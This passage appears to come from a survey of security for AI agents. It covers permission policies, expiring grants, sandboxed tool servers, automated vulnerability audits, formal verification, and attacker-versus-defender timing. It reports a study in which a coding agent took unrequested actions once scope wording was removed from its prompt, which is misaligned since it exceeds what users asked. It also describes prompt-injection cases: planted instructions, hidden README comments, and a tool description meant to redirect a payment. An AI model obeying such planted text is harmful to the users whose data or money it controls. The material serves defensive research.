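2. During a task, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each flow of information between users, agents, tools and databases.
3. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with its policies, starting with the most specific, and applies the first match. The policy can allow the call, deny it or ask the user.
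4. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call.

One policy blocks sensitive writes and commands that follow from unfiltered outside information. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.82% against IsolateGPT and never against SEAgent.

SEAgent raised two false alarms in its single-agent tests, a rate of 5.13% among tasks that used three or more tools. In both cases, the agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would stop the false alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, an attacker could then plant text there that triggers the same sensitive tools.

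The graph can't always distinguish an attack from a legitimate request. In one of the paper's examples, a homeowner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's message substitutes a different ID. The genuine request and the attack follow the same path from message to door, so a policy can't block the attack without also blocking the genuine request.

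Step 4 goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. A policy with a misspelt label may never match, in which case SEAgent will allow the calls that the policy should have stopped. One policy printed in the paper has "integrality" where the label is "integrity", although the test results suggest that the working version was correct. The evidence is weaker for groups of agents, because the researchers worked through an example attack but ran their multi-agent benchmark without enforcing any policies.

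PORTICO adds a time limit to permissions. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that must add a timeout setting to `api.py` and then carry it over to `serialization.py`.

1. A task contract gives the agent `api.py` and its tests from the start, and makes `serialization.py` available on request.
2. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO checks the contract and issues temporary handles for reading and editing it.
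3. The agent edits the file through those handles.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles. The agent may remember the file's name, but it can no longer open the file.

PORTICO changes permissions only in response to events from trusted sources, such as tests it started itself or a person's approval, so the agent can't change a permission by announcing that it has finished or needs more time.

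Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of expiry by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten tasks. PORTICO then refused all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed them all. The test confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often agents would misuse old permissions.

Expiry and narrow permissions can also keep agents from completing tasks. On a larger set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 of 185 under a fixed allowlist. In a supplementary test, they completed 31 of 42 runs with expiry and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts withdrew a permission too early, and some agents didn't ask for it again.

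PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions in the main experiments. But the contracts defined both what PORTICO enforced and what counted as forbidden, so this result can't show that they were well written. PORTICO also has to determine which files and services a shell command will affect, which many command filters failed to do. When it can't classify a command, it refuses it or asks for approval.

### Narrower permissions for tool servers

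*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind Android's app permissions to tool servers, which usually run with all the rights of the person who starts them.

1. A language model reads a server's code and documentation and lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. It does this five times, and a second model merges the lists into a manifest.
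2. The server's developer reviews the manifest.
3. When the server starts, the user narrows each capability to particular folders, settings or web addresses.
4. AgentBound runs the server in a Docker container that provides only those.

The researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two agreed on 787 of 816 decisions (96.4%). Of the 29 errors, 23 left out a capability, which would make a server fail rather than give it too much access. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is weaker evidence because the researchers asked the developers of 96 servers, and only about 21 gave a clear verdict.

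A manifest derived from code lists what a server does, including anything it shouldn't do. If a weather server contains an unnecessary shell command, the model will probably list shell access as a requirement. The attack tests avoided this problem because the manifests came from harmless versions of the servers or from the researchers.

AgentBound stopped the attacks in eight of 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, and some of the attacks in a ninth. It blocked servers from contacting unlisted addresses or reading unlisted files. It couldn't stop an SQL injection into a database the server was allowed to use, or a tool description containing instructions for the agent to redirect a cryptocurrency payment. AgentBound installs each server's package before restricting network access, so a malicious installation script could still send data out. The container added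 a few tenths of a second at start-up and less than a millisecond to each operation.

The Open Agent Passport checks each tool call against a policy before it runs. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested it in a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a strict one. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds.

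If the 879 attempts were independent, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. They probably weren't independent, because contestants can repeat and refine an idea. *APort Vault* (2026), a follow-up that replays people's attacks on 14 models from eight laboratories, describes the earlier result as covering one tier of the contest.

The fall to 0% is mostly due to the design. The policy is fixed and sits outside the model, so persuading the model to make a different request doesn't change what the policy allows. A policy that refused everything would also score 0%, so the result means little unless we also know what share of legitimate requests the strict policy allowed.

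According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a rival system, the Open Agent Passport refuses calls when the check itself fails and keeps signed, linked records to reveal tampering. But it identifies the agent rather than the person behind each message. If a company's support agent serves both staff and strangers, that check alone doesn't establish whose request the agent is carrying out, so the agent can still become a confused deputy.

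### What the systems take for granted

| System | Code that must work correctly | What the policy's author must get right |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE | The monitor and the code that supplies its facts | The rules |
| SEAgent | The graph, the decision engine and the tools themselves | The labels, and a policy for every dangerous flow |
| PORTICO | The monitor, its catalogue of what tools do, and the host's sandbox | Which files to grant, and when each grant ends |
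| AgentBound | Docker, the Linux kernel and the software that installs and runs servers | A manifest with nothing unnecessary, and narrow choices by the user |
| Open Agent Passport | The enforcement framework | A policy strict enough for the task |

Rashidi found that every enforcement system in the survey assumes a correct policy, and that none of the studies examined what happens when the person writing the policy makes a mistake. A developer in a hurry may grant access to a whole folder because listing the right files takes longer, and even a check that works perfectly will then let the agent open files it shouldn't.

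Even a reasonable policy can permit actions that nobody wanted. In one study that Rashidi cites, removing a sentence about the authorised scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent already had permission for those actions, so a permission check alone would have allowed them. PORTICO's narrower grants might have blocked some, but nobody in the survey had tested this.

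Developers can catch some policy mistakes by testing each rule with one call that should succeed and one that should fail. The calls that should fail matter more, because ordinary use rarely includes them.

### Searching for the remaining bugs

Existing harnesses and tool servers contain too much code to rebuild at once, so developers also need ways to find flaws in that code. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit.

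1. AgentLens maps the agent's components and the connections between them.
2. It marks likely weaknesses on the map, using public vulnerability reports and its own scan of the code, and adds the agent's existing defences.
3. It looks for paths from outside input, such as a project file, to a sensitive operation, such as running a command.
4. A language model writes a realistic conversation of up to five turns to test each path.
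5. AgentLens runs the conversation and checks whether a security violation occurs. Experts then review the findings.

The researchers audited Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. They tested 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which have CVE numbers. An audit took about 40 minutes on average. In Aider, a project's README file could supply an internal address where cloud machines get credentials. Aider asked the user to confirm before requesting the address but never checked where it led.

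To measure what the audit misses, Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on an OpenClaw version with 20 known flaws. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that AgentLens used, was also tested on its own three times and found no flaws in one attempt and two in each of the others. AgentLens reports a flaw only after triggering it, which partly explains the lack of false alarms but also means that it can miss flaws it fails to trigger.

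| Tool | Confirmed in Langflow | Confirmed in Aider |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLens | 11 | 8 |
| AgentFuzz, which tests single prompts | 3 | 0 |
| Agent Audit, which reads code without running it | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit produced many false alarms in Aider, and in Langflow it flagged dummy keys in test files as real. AgentLens's developers ran this comparison themselves, so independent tests might show a smaller difference.

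Some of the 44 vulnerabilities are not broken permission checks, and repairing a check's code wouldn't necessarily prevent them. In six of the 12 with CVE numbers, outside text, such as comments hidden in a README file, misled the model.

There is less evidence for tools that scan MCP servers. Wang and colleagues' *MCPGuard* mainly surveys other tools and gives no detection or false-alarm rates, although its full title refers to automatic detection of vulnerabilities. One of the surveyed tools, the similarly named MCP-Guard, starts with a quick search for known patterns, then uses a trained classifier, and passes uncertain cases to a language model.

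### What a proof covers

An audit can't show that it has found every flaw. Formal verification can prove mathematically that code has a precisely stated property for every input the proof covers. Anderson wanted permission checks small enough to analyze completely, but even small systems used to take enormous effort to verify. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify the seL4 operating-system kernel.

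Language models can now write many such proofs. One might show that a single-threaded program using a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. A failed attempt at a proof can reveal a bug, which developers must fix before a proof is possible.

A proof like this for vLLM's video decoder could have ruled out the overflow that let attackers take over the server. It would not have prevented the flaw in AI Engine, which let a subscriber become an administrator without any memory error.

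A proof also depends on its specification, the exact statement of what the code should do. Suppose a developer specifies that a file check must approve only paths that begin with `/work/shop`. The faulty check shown earlier meets that specification, so the developer could prove it correct even though it exposes the payroll.

A proof about a library doesn't cover the program that calls it, the kernel beneath it or a second tool that opens files without going through the library. A proof for single-threaded programs doesn't extend to multithreaded ones, and a proof for inputs up to a set size doesn't cover larger inputs.

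Finally, a check that has been proven correct will still enforce a mistaken policy. If the policy lets the agent edit the folder that holds its own settings, the agent can rewrite its permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore calls for formal verification of the policies themselves, which is still an open research problem.

### Whether AI bug finding favours defenders

Both sides can use these tools. Suppose that, after a program's release, attackers need *A* days to find a flaw and defenders need *D*. Developers then take *R* days to repair it, and a user takes *I* days to install the update. Attackers can exploit the flaw on that user's computer for

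*D* + *R* + *I* − *A* days,

provided the result is positive. If AI shortens *A* and *D* equally, the period stays the same. Faster discovery helps defenders only if they find the flaw first or also speed up repairs and updates.

Repairs often take weeks, as they did for the tool-server flaws that Shi and colleagues studied. Finding many flaws at once, as OpenAI did in the Linux kernel, can slow repairs further.

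Defenders have the advantage before release, when they can find and fix flaws before anyone installs the software. A 40-minute audit could run before every new version. Defenders can also replace an unsafe construction throughout a program, which removes flaws that nobody has found yet. Attackers have no comparable shortcut, although they need only one working flaw.

AI bug finding is therefore likely to help defenders most with new code and with harnesses that update themselves. Attackers probably gain more from software already in use, especially small tool servers without an active maintainer. Anyone can search the open-source ones for flaws, and there may be nobody to fix them.
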